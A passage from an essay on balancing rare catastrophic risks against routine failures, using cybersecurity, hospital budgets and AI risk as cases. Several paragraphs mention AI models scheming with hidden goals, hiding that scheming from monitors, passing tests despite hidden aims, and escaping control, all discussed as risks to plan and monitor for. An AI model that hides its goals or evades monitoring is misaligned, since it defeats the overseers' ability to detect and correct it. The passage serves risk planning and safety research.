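In comments on his essay, Barak reduces this problem by naming two developments that would change his mind. The first is models starting to behave in ways explained only by persistent goals of their own, which stay the same whether a model is doing a task or monitoring another model. The second is companies switching from many separate AI agents with limited information to a single system that everyone talks to and that remembers everything. He recommends monitoring models throughout training so that developers can catch scheming before models become good at hiding it.

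Even someone who thinks a severe scenario is too speculative to justify broad restrictions can therefore use it to work out what to look for. The Boer officer, for example, used the least likely scenario on his list to decide where to send scouts.

### Ordinary attacks with new tools

Cybersecurity offers a recent test of whether unusual threats deserve most of the attention. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

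The finding supports critics who worry that organisations neglect routine defences. One reader of Schneier's 2010 essay complained that staff at his own workplace spent time fixing theoretical flaws and ignored the weak passwords that intruders might use. Barak blames much of today's insecurity on similar chores left undone. Many hospitals and city governments can't afford full-time staff to install updates and configure systems correctly. He expects AI agents to make this work affordable, and thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers.

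An increase in ordinary attacks can change what an organisation should fund, even if severe attacks become no less likely. Suppose a hospital faces 200 ordinary attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of succeeding and doing $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million a year, and better passwords and faster updates would prevent 90% of it, or $1.8 million. For the same price, the hospital could buy a specialised defence that would cut the damage from a rare new kind of attack from $300 million to $150 million. The specialised defence is the better choice if the chance of such an attack is above 1.2% a year. If ordinary attacks triple, routine security saves $5.4 million a year, and the specialised defence is better only if that chance is above 3.6%.

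The National Cyber Security Centre's finding is weaker evidence about the most capable attackers, because it covers only attacks that people noticed and probably leaves out many by the best-resourced states. A company protecting the weights of an advanced AI model has more reason than a hospital to worry about attackers who leave no trace. The company still needs good passwords, since a capable attacker will use any easy way in.

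### Safeguards that both sides accept

Critics and defenders can both accept planning with several scenarios, which the Covid Inquiry recommended and Barak's essay uses. The scenarios should differ in how they test the plan, not only in how much damage they would do. A reactor operator needs to plan for a slow leak as well as a burst pipe, and a health ministry needs to plan for a disease it can contain as well as one it can't. An AI company could test its plans against a sudden escape by a model and against a run of small errors that its staff don't connect. It should change the details of the scenarios from time to time, because people adapt to known tests.

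Stating a probability, or at least a range, makes it harder for a worst case to grow unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe and could reasonably refuse to give one, but they could still discuss a break-even probability. Planners should also state the severe consequences of both acting and not acting, so that nobody can win the argument by describing a disaster on only one side.

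Sunstein's evidence suggests that numbers alone won't be enough. He cites research in which people's outrage at nuclear waste affected how threatened they felt about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced the effect of outrage, but only to that of a 2,000-fold increase. Showing people what they would give up for a precaution may work better. In another study he cites, frequent travellers were willing to give up less money and waiting time than other people to reduce the small risk of an air disaster, probably because they would have to do so more often.

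An organisation can also reserve part of its budget for common failures before anyone presents a severe scenario, so that a frightening presentation doesn't draw money away from routine work. Neither the Kemeny Commission's findings nor the National Cyber Security Centre's show how much to reserve. A hospital might start with the cost of keeping all its software up to date and fund other projects from what remains. It should change the reserve if routine work stops reducing losses.

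Some spending helps with both common and severe problems, so planners don't have to choose between them. One of Schneier's readers noted that lightning strikes are rare but can start fires, which people prepare for anyway. To defend against biological attacks, Barak recommends early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, all of which would also help in a natural pandemic. He also favours research on making AI systems trustworthy, because it would reduce the danger of losing control of them and allow governments to use them for oversight.

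For risks that are hard to study, planners can write down what evidence would raise or lower each risk's priority and when they will next review it. An AI company that funds work on scheming might commit to expanding it if monitors find a model pursuing the same hidden goal in different tasks. Deciding what evidence should reduce the funding is harder, because a model with hidden aims could pass the same tests as a model without them. The company could wait to cut the funding until its monitors had reliably caught models that researchers had trained to scheme.
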